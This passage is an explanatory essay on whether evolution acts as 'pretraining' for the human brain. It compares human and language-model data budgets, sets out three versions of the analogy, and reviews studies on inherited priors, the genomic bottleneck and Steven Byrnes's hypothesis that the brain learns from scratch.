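# Evolution as pretraining: does the genome give human learning a head start?

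## The analogy and the gap in data it is meant to explain

The "evolution as pretraining" analogy compares the history of the human brain to the training of an artificial neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, over many examples, to improve the program's outputs. Developers train a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the data, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous and varied corpus. Fine-tuning, which is much shorter, then adapts the model to particular tasks. In the analogy, natural selection pretrained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a person's lifetime of learning is only fine-tuning.

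People compare evolution to pretraining because humans seem to learn from very little data. Sample efficiency is the term for how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

### Counting words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the simplest version of the count in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which developers measure text) between birth and adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a nominal rate of 1.3 tokens to the word. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years would give about 270 million tokens, so Patel rounds down, but the difference hardly matters here.

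A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is a realistic size. Willison (2026) reports 45 trillion for Inkling, an open model released in July 2026, though that total includes images, audio and video. Forty trillion is 200,000 times 200 million. Patel's phrase, "close to a million fold", fits a corpus of around 200 trillion tokens.

The human word count is also uncertain, by a factor of about 13. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts the low end at 30 million words by age 20, for someone who grows up with little talk and no reading. Someone from a talkative home hears about 200 million, and reading two or three books a week brings the total to 400 million. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore receives about 80,000 to a million times as much language as a person. Frank also points out that children at the low end can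 still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

None of these ratios measures sample efficiency directly, because the definition holds skill fixed and a frontier model ends up knowing far more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any one adult. Small models allow a fairer comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* tracks a research model with 410 million weights on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. After training on about 300 billion tokens, the model chooses correctly 80% of the time, while guessing would score about half. That much text is over 2,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13, though the paper describes the comparison as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

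A newer result suggests that the gap is more than a fixed multiple. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) assumes that children gain evidence about a word each time they hear it, and that the total grows as age raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, every hearing adds the same amount, and if it is above 1, later hearings add more. Across 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, the estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly a three-year-old's total, and their κ stayed near 1. The child data come from parents' reports of which words their children say, so some of the acceleration may be in talking rather than learning. Frank's two main explanations for the rest are that memory and processing speed mature, and that children use the language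 they already have to work out new words.

The gap also appears in driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that even if all 16 years of earlier physical experience count as training data, the total is still a thousand to ten thousand times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Patel also argues that the gap persists after pretraining. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each new skill they want a pretrained model to have, whereas an educated adult can learn a programming language without being taught by a hundred professors.

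### Counting the senses

Word counts leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. An appendix to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to compare vision with text by measuring both in bits. It uses *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006), which suggests, based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas, that a human retina sends out about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the appendix adds only 20% for it. On these figures, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over some 200 million waking seconds. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child has therefore received about 15 times as much data, or about 4 times as much if each token is counted as the 16 bits it takes up in storage.

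So the gap changes sign, at least when measured at this point. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives rates for other points along the path from eye to action, and the result varies enormously depending on which rate is used. The totals below use the same 200 million seconds and the same text corpus for each rate.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text corpus |
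|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ bits | 2,000 times larger |
| Optic nerve of one eye, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ bits | 125 times larger |
| Output of both retinas (LessWrong appendix) | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 times larger |
| Perception and action (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ bits | 80,000 times smaller |

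The bottom row is based on measurements of tasks such as typing, memory contests and video games, in which people handle about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain absorbs much more than this without noticing, and use the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex did reorganise, but it only had to register that edges now fell within a 40-degree range instead of 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

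Estimates that convert sensory input into tokens are no more settled. Patel estimates that a childhood provides tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the 40-trillion-token corpus is 400 times larger. In *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, Jose Miguel Cruz y Celis counted every receptor and estimated 31,728 trillion tokens by age 30, then lowered the figure to 157 trillion after a reader pointed out how little of the signal gets through the optic nerve.

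Another reply, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that people born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and are no less intelligent for it. Patel makes this point about blind and deaf people, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, extends the point to people who are both deaf and blind, and asks that any chart of human sensory data include them.

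The strength of the reply depends on how much sensory data remains without sight. Byrnes, working from memory, puts vision at over 99% of sensory data, which would leave a blind child with about a seventh as many bits as the text corpus. According to a guess in the appendix, hearing, touch, balance and body position together might double the visual total, so a blind child would still receive many times more data than the corpus contains. Either way, abundant visual data cannot be what makes people intelligent, and sight was the main reason for thinking that the senses fill the gap.

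### A notation for genomes and lifetimes

Frank's 2023 paper lists three possible explanations for the gap: evolutionary history, rich sensory experience, and the social interaction through which children get their language. The evolutionary explanation has several versions, and some notation helps distinguish them.

Let *g* be a genome. It builds a starting brain:

*w*₀ = build(*g*)

A lifetime of data *D* then turns the starting brain into an experienced one:

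*w* = learn(*w*₀, *D*, *g*)

Here *w* stands for the strengths of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, which are usually compared to a neural network's weights. The starting values *w*₀ are the initialization. Developers set these at random when they train a new model, but start from already trained weights when they fine-tune an existing one. The genome also appears inside *learn* because genes continue to act after birth and help determine how synapses change with experience, what feels rewarding, and when different abilities mature.

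A prior is whatever a learner assumes before it sees any data. In this notation, it can come from the values in *w*₀, from how *learn* works, or both. A brain could start with random synapses and still have a strong prior if its wiring plan and learning rule made some conclusions much easier to reach than others.

Learning within one life is the inner loop, in which *D* changes *w* and *g* stays fixed. Evolution is the outer loop, a slow search over learners that changes *g* from one generation to the next according to how many offspring each animal leaves. Synapses are not inherited, so anything evolution contributes to a newborn's brain has to come through *g*.

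### Three versions of the analogy

The **trained-weights version** takes "evolution did the pretraining" literally: the initial weights, *w*₀, already contain knowledge and skill. The genome acts as a compressed file of these pretrained weights, and learning over a lifetime adjusts them a little.

The **in-context version** of the analogy compares a human life to a single long conversation with a trained language model. During a conversation, the model can learn from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. A frontier model shown one example of an unfamiliar notation, for instance, will often use the notation correctly from then on. In this version, pretraining produces a model that can learn, much as evolution produced an animal that can learn. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called pretraining a crude form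 of evolution.

In the **source-code version**, *g* corresponds to the program that developers write before training starts. It specifies an architecture (how the units connect), a learning rule and a set of rewards. The weights in *w*₀ are random or nearly random, and the lifetime corresponds to the entire training run, with childhood as pretraining and driving lessons as fine-tuning. Byrnes's hypothesis that most of the brain learns from scratch fits this version.

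| In a human being | Trained-weights version | In-context version | Source-code version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | Pretraining | Developers' search for better training code |
| Genome, *g* | File of pretrained weights | Pretrained weights, fixed from now on | Training code |
| Starting brain, *w*₀ | Pretrained model | Model with an empty prompt | Randomly initialized network |
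| Lifetime of data, *D* | Fine-tuning data | Prompt or conversation | All the training data |
| Learning, *learn* | Fine-tuning | In-context learning | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Experienced brain, *w* | Fine-tuned model | Model's internal state late in the conversation | Finished model |

The fair comparison for a person's 200 million tokens depends on the version of the analogy. In the trained-weights version it is the amount of fine-tuning data, and in the in-context version it is the length of a prompt. It is the full corpus only in the source-code version, so the ratio of 200,000 is a like-for-like figure only in that version. The choice of version also matters for forecasting, because Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors method (2020) estimates the computation that human-level AI will need from the computation used by brains, lifetimes and evolution.

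### Arguments at cross purposes

Online discussions of the analogy often go wrong because the participants have different versions in mind, or because one person changes version halfway through. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT, switches versions in this way. It opens with a friend's amazement at how little data children need to learn language, and replies with the trained-weights version, in which a child is "merely fine-tuning" on top of strong prior knowledge from evolution. A paragraph later it moves to the in-context version, in which DNA corresponds to the network's weights and "earlier in the conversation" corresponds to "earlier in life". In this version, ChatGPT knows about Lincoln only in the sense that a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven.

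One commenter answered that the genome is far too small to hold what people know, and that about 99.9% of the information in human synapses comes from experience. This objection applies to the trained-weights version. The author replied that the analogy compared roles, with the training loop as evolution and the model as the evolved animal, which defends the in-context version. Another commenter proposed "dna = training code", the source-code version, but also allowed for "a lot of built-in preset weights" at gestation, which is partly the trained-weights version. The author later withdrew most of the post.

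In the thread under *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, somebody asked whether the count should include millions of years of evolution. Byrnes said no, because evolution resembles a search over architectures, learning settings and reward functions. A commenter objected that the folds and wiring of the cortex restrict what each area can learn, so that "evolution gives a foundational model that we fine tune with our own experiences". Byrnes replied that in image recognition, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, will learn very different things from the same data than a network that connects every unit to every other in the next layer. The architecture supplies a strong bias without any pretraining. Both had been describing the source-code version for most of the exchange, and the commenter then agreed that evolution does not supply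 working synaptic weights and that "pretraining" had been the wrong word.

Even a careful writer's use of "pretraining" can be misread. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes people as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Those two decades are childhood and adolescence, which fits the source-code version of the analogy. In the trained-weights version, pretraining finished before the driver was born.

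## The case that evolution did the pretraining

A newborn zebra stands and follows its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned to run by trial and error. Karpathy used this example in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and concluded that evolution must have some way of writing a brain's weights into DNA. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but training a network to imitate internet text also produces something with built-in knowledge and ability, so Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution".

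The same idea had already appeared in a 2021 essay on the blog gibipara92. The essay responds to a common complaint that a two-year-old nephew can recognise any dog after seeing two, while a neural network needs thousands. Its answer is that the nephew has seen millions of dogs through the eyes of his ancestors, because ancestors who were slow to recognise wolves got eaten. On this view, gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, has the same role as evolution, though the two work very differently. Jacob Buckman sees a closer likeness in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait from one generation to the next follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

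"Through the eyes of his ancestors" is an overstatement, because very little of what any one ancestor saw could reach the genome. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that selection, over a vast number of lives, favoured brains that start with useful assumptions. A learner with good assumptions needs less data, and a count of the words one person encounters leaves out the process that produced those assumptions.

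### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel objected that three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse, so evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm for learning during a lifetime. Karpathy agreed that the weights are "obviously" not stored in DNA as such, and that the genome must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. Patel then argued that if evolution supplies a way to find knowledge and pretraining supplies the knowledge itself, the analogy fails unless pretraining also teaches a model how to learn.

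"You're right to push back on it," Karpathy replied, and separated two things that pretraining does. A model picks up facts, and it also develops internal machinery for spotting and continuing patterns, including the machinery for in-context learning. Karpathy thinks the facts may hold models back, and would like to strip them out and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. Karpathy thus changed position, from the trained-weights version of the analogy to the in-context version. The zebra example supports only the trained-weights version, and only for skills like running, which may depend on different parts of the brain from those that learn algebra.

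In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position in between in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called the difference in sample efficiency a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter much in practice. People adapt on several timescales, from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions. Amodei places in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning. He places pretraining earlier, between evolution and long-term learning, because a language model starts from random weights, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. If that is right, a training corpus has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood, and nobody can say what share of the 40 trillion tokens replaces each.

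The inherited part may also include a schedule for development. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes the inherited part as a starting architecture and set of weights, plus a developmental programme that gradually makes perception and action more complex. The paper also raises the objection that this only moves the problem from the individual's development to evolution.

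### What people bring to a new game

If people learn fast because of what they already assume, then hiding the cues they rely on should slow them down. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a platform game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players weren't told the goal. The researchers redrew the game to hide various cues but kept the layout and the shortest route the same, and they recruited 120 new players for each version.

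| What the redrawn game hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is, by turning it into a plain block | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder also looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What and where the objects are, by adding decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
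| All these cues together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random and many gave up, so 20 minutes is probably an underestimate. The most useful assumptions were very general. Expecting that anything that stands out is worth investigating, or that similar-looking things behave alike, helped more than knowing that keys open doors.

To check whether the redrawn games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Hiding objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

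The results from this smaller game also limit what the experiment can explain. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers redrew it without familiar textures. The program took about 4 million either way. Removing the textures therefore reduced the human lead from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold, which is still large. The players' other assumptions, such as those about gravity and arrow keys, may account for the rest, but the experiment never made people as slow as the program.

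Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, went the other way and gave human-like assumptions to a machine. Their program, EMPA, describes any game as a set of objects of different kinds, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It weighs each possible description θ against what it has observed, using Bayes' rule:

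p(θ | *s*, *a*) ∝ p(*s* | θ, *a*) p(θ)

Here *s* is the sequence of game states so far and *a* the actions taken. A description becomes more probable the better it predicted what happened. EMPA starts by treating all descriptions as equally likely, so its prior lies in the language they are written in. That language can't express, for example, one object affecting another from a distance. Even so, with ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA plans with the most probable one and seeks out things it hasn't touched before in order to touch them.

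The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games drawn entirely in coloured blocks. They measured learning efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how quickly. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. A standard deep reinforcement learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

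EMPA had two large advantages, though. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person has to pick them out of the picture, and its descriptions used a subset of the language in which the games were programmed. Few learners get a prior that fits their world so well. Commenters under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagreed about whether EMPA counts as evidence. One dismissed it because it isn't a deep learning system. Another answered that if good priors allow a known algorithm to match people, much of the human advantage must be in the priors. EMPA's results support that for these games, but it also needed its planning and exploration. When the researchers replaced directed exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps.

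### Inherited or learned in childhood

Neither study separates inherited priors from those learned in childhood. The players had years of experience with ladders and doors, and with other video games, and Tsividis and colleagues attribute human assumptions to "evolution, development and culture" together. Dubey and colleagues do point out that the most useful assumptions appear earliest. Infants have a rough idea of objects by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't quickly recognize particular objects until around 18 to 24 months. That order is consistent with inheritance, but a two-month-old has also had several hundred waking hours of visual experience.

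Newborns give a cleaner test. *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* notes that human babies and young chicks are drawn soon after birth to face-like patterns and to things that move as animals do. Newborn babies are less drawn to a walking figure when it is upside down. Evolution has evidently supplied these specific preferences. But a preference for looking at faces is much less than knowledge of what faces look like, and it may work mainly by affecting what the newborn learns from.

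Early skill can also be misleading evidence of inheritance. Chicks raised with only a single object to look at can soon recognise things by shape, which seemed strong evidence that their sense of shape is inborn. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving around in it. They used the images to train transformers, the type of network behind language models, starting from random weights. The training rewarded the networks for representing images close together in time as similar. Trained networks grouped new objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped objects by colour. Chicks may still inherit their sense of shape, but its early appearance is not enough to show that they do.

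With artificial networks, researchers can control what is inherited. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved the starting weights of networks. In each generation, they trained copies of the networks briefly, scored them after training, and bred from the best. The offspring inherited the weights their parents had before training, plus small random changes, so they did not directly inherit anything their parents had learned. Before training, the evolved networks were no better than ordinary ones at balancing a pole. Both dropped it within about seven steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. On a second task, matching plants and animals to their attributes, ordinary networks needed 1,597 passes through the data, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

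Starting weights can therefore speed up learning without containing any visible skill, which is close to what Karpathy ended up claiming for evolution. But these networks evolved on the same task they then had to learn, whereas people learn quickly in situations their ancestors never met. The networks also inherited every weight individually, and no genome could encode weights that way.

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. The difference came from meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights over many related tasks until the network learns quickly. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning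 to transfer the assumptions of a Bayesian model to a network. The network could then learn artificial languages from a few examples, and it beat a standard network on some features of English.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this head start is fragile. With longer training, the network got worse at strings it hadn't seen. In one test language, every string is a run of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 *a*'s, the network ended strings correctly up to 38 *a*'s but ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian model had learned the actual rule and could handle any length. Well and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gave the network a favourable starting point but not a true prior, meaning a set of probabilities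 that keeps restraining what it learns. A favourable starting point would be enough for the trained-weights version of the analogy. The failure on long strings is the bigger problem, because people who learn the rule can apply it at any length.

*Teasing Apart* also found that meta-learned weights reduced, and sometimes removed, the differences in performance between network architectures. The same prior can be built into either the weights or the architecture, so we cannot tell from how fast people learn whether they inherit weights or a wiring plan.

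### A lifetime as a prompt

The in-context version reverses the data gap by comparing a person's lifetime of data with a prompt. Amodei mentions prompts of a million tokens. A person's 200 million tokens of language would be 200 times as much, so the model has less data than the person. The model can also learn a lot from its prompt, such as how to use an unfamiliar notation after one example.

Patel compared how much information a language model stores per token when it learns from training and when it learns from a prompt. He used the version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, that has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. He estimated that the weights store 0.07 bits per training token, while each token in a prompt adds about 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory, or 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning, because a token itself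 takes up only about 16 bits and the rest of the 320 kilobytes comes from the model's own processing of it. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to what a person has in mind right now.

Buckman briefly argues against the analogy, pointing out that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. This is a serious problem for language, because a child has to learn to speak from its 200 million tokens, while a model has already learned English, and a great deal else, before the prompt begins. To match the child, a model that had never been trained on any human language would have to learn one from its prompt. A model also loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it, whereas a person can remember a childhood lesson for decades. The analogy fits an adult learning a new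 tool much better than a child learning to talk.

### The cost of each added skill

If pretraining makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn a new skill with about as little help and practice as a person needs. Patel's main objection is that it doesn't. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that companies pay hundreds of experts for each skill, and that a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

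Defenders of the in-context version can reply that all this training still changes the weights, and so still corresponds to evolution. Patel raised a difficulty with this when he asked Amodei why anyone would build practice environments to teach models Slack if models already learn efficiently from their prompts. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on a wide range of tasks. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web, and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects practice on many kinds of task to have the same effect.

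That answer could be used to excuse any amount of data, unless each further skill takes less training as training gets broader. If each one still takes a lot, the models have not acquired the general ability to learn that evolution is supposed to have given people. What companies spend on training can't settle this alone, because a company may have good reason to train in a skill that a long prompt could teach. Patel notes in his own essay that the cost of training is spread over billions of sessions.

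### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised a different problem with Patel in November 2025. He accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, and he treats driving as partly a matter of vision. He says a five-year-old who has spent most of life at home can already recognise cars well enough to drive. He thinks evolution probably did not help as much with "language and math and coding". His argument rests mainly on mathematics and coding, which are too recent for selection to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, he said, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

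The blog gibipara92 had anticipated a version of this objection about smartphones. Our ancestors didn't have them, but people design phones for other people, and a phone that was hard to learn wouldn't sell. This argument could also apply to programming languages and mathematical notation. It is less convincing for mathematics itself, because people didn't design mathematical objects such as prime numbers to be easy to understand.

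A better reply is that old assumptions can help with new problems. The most valuable assumptions in Dubey's game were general, and expecting similar things to follow similar rules might help with algebra as much as with platforms. Neither Dubey nor Tsividis tested anything like algebra, so this remains a guess. Sutskever's alternative still depends on evolution, because the genome would have to provide the better machine learning. Evolution's contribution would then be a better learning algorithm rather than trained weights, which is the source-code version of the analogy.

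## The case that the brain learns from scratch

The simplest argument against inherited weights is that the genome is too small to store them. Human DNA contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes is higher because it allows a full byte for each letter. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing just one bit for each would take over 12 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome holds.

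One bit per synapse is also too low, because a list of connections has to identify the neurons they join. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) allows 37 bits per synapse, enough to pick one target out of 100 billion neurons. That comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Only very small animals have few enough synapses for the genome to list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, well within its genome's capacity, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

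### What a small genome can build

Zador thinks animals are born with some of their wiring already in place. A genome can contain rules instead of a list of connections, and a short rule can wire a very large network. "Connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, produces a grid of any size. Zador thinks evolution found much more useful rules, and that they explain most animal behaviour better than clever learning does. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for instance, still dig the burrows typical of their own. One of Zador's lecture slides reads "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." Sutskever suggested the opposite, that people may have better machine learning.

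Zador calls the limited capacity of DNA the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it is an advantage. Rules short enough to fit in the genome are likely to be general, but developers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its weights, including whatever is specific to the old task. A bigger genome was possible, since the marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as a person.

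*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a trained network's weights could be compressed. A large network did the task, and a much smaller "genomic" network took labels for any two of its neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the genomic one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the genomic one's outputs, and repeated the cycle many times. They then measured how well a newly rebuilt large network performed with no further training. In the table, compression is the number of weights in the large network divided by the number in the genomic one.

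| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for a fully trained network) |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to a fully trained network |
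| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to a fully trained network |

Guessing would score 10% on the digits and photographs, so these results show that a small set of rules can produce weights that already contain a skill. *DNA to AI*, Diamond's news release about the study, puts the compression implied by a human brain at 400,000-fold, over 100 times the best result in the table. Larger networks may compress further, because the labels that tell neurons apart grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but the networks in these experiments were far smaller than a brain. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input. The method again produced weights that worked as well as ordinary ones and were far more compressible.

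The method also writes what each large network learned back into its genome. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that real evolution cannot do this, but they argue that natural selection can produce a similar result by favouring animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly, until the behaviour becomes innate.

Their results give less support to the idea that inherited skill makes learning faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved at the same rate as networks with random starting weights. Networks prepared on digits were slightly slower to learn a new task, recognising clothes. Networks prepared on photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the data instead of about 20, and the genomic network did as well here as a direct copy of all the weights. Transferring only the first two layers, which detect simple features, still sped up learning,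 but transferring only the last two slowed it down. If brains are similar, evolution could usefully pass on the early stages of vision, while more specific knowledge might get in the way.

The genome is therefore too small to store a separate, unrelated value for each synapse, but it could still store a short set of rules that generates the weights. Its size also doesn't limit how much searching evolution did to find its contents. A learning rule might take a few lines to write down and hundreds of millions of years to discover. We have to study brains to find out whether people inherit useful weights.

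### Byrnes's hypothesis

Byrnes thinks that most of the brain inherits no useful weights. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He thinks this describes the cortex (the folded outer sheet involved in language and planning), the striatum (which helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). He estimates that these three parts make up over 90% of the human brain by volume.

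The brainstem and hypothalamus, in contrast, work from birth. They control innate behaviour and supply the rewards and other signals that train the rest of the brain. The brainstem has its own visual system. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. Byrnes's hypothesis can similarly explain how Karpathy's newborn zebra runs before its cortex has learned anything, since the brainstem can control running.

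Much about the learning parts is innate too, so this is not a "blank slate" theory. Genes determine their learning rules, their large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Byrnes says the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. A behaviour can even be both innate and learned from scratch. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird would practise until it produced the song typical of its species, without having to copy another bird.

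### The evidence for it

Byrnes believes the hypothesis mainly because it has kept working for him. He has assumed it for years while trying to explain many facts about neuroscience and psychology. He expected a false assumption to lead quickly to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. Others will find this evidence hard to weigh, because Byrnes is judging his own explanations, and someone who assumed that the cortex inherits skills might be just as satisfied with theirs.

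Newborns provide a more direct test. If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce whatever a newborn can do. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Babies seem to copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. By three months, a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and learning may begin in the womb.

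These complications also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because an early skill could come from the brainstem or from learning before birth. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals raised with their eyelids sewn shut. Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without retinal waves, spontaneous activity in the eye before it opens, which might serve as training data.

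A cortex that does nothing useful at birth could still have non-random weights. The evolved networks of Midler and Pan Vazquez showed no skill before training, yet they learned faster than ordinary networks. Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of a digit-reading network, and its score fell to chance, but it still learned unusually fast. Evidence about newborn behaviour can therefore count against inherited skills without ruling out starting weights that speed up learning.

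Byrnes's third argument starts from "cortical uniformity", the idea that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. One learning algorithm could produce the adult cortex's abilities in vision, speech, movement and planning from different inputs and training signals, much as developers can train transformers on text, images or music. The premise is controversial because areas of cortex differ in their layers, cell types and development. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, and points out that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six. Even if he is right, a shared algorithm doesn't imply random starting weights. Two fine-tuned models can have the same architecture and learning rule but start from different pretrained weights.

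The last argument is about wiring that seems random on a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify every connection, and notes that genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a similar structure. If each animal mixes its signals differently, the genome can't specify in advance how the neurons that receive a particular mixture should respond, so those neurons have to learn. This would also explain why evolution hasn't produced better starting weights.

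The argument is much weaker for the cortex. The same commenter accepted it for the cerebellum and the fly, but objected that neighbouring cells in the cortex usually carry similar signals, so random mixing among them would matter little. Connections between the cortex's layers also follow specific patterns. The best evidence for random wiring therefore comes from the cerebellum, which human intelligence can largely do without. Byrnes himself says that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job.

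Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, and thinks most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, as agreeing that the cortex learns from scratch. His list of likely opponents includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as probabilistic programs. He also says that people who use phrases like "evolutionary pretraining" are rejecting his hypothesis, because such phrases imply that the cortex produces useful behaviour from the start. He criticises Zador for discussing innateness in the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely.

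### The genome as source code

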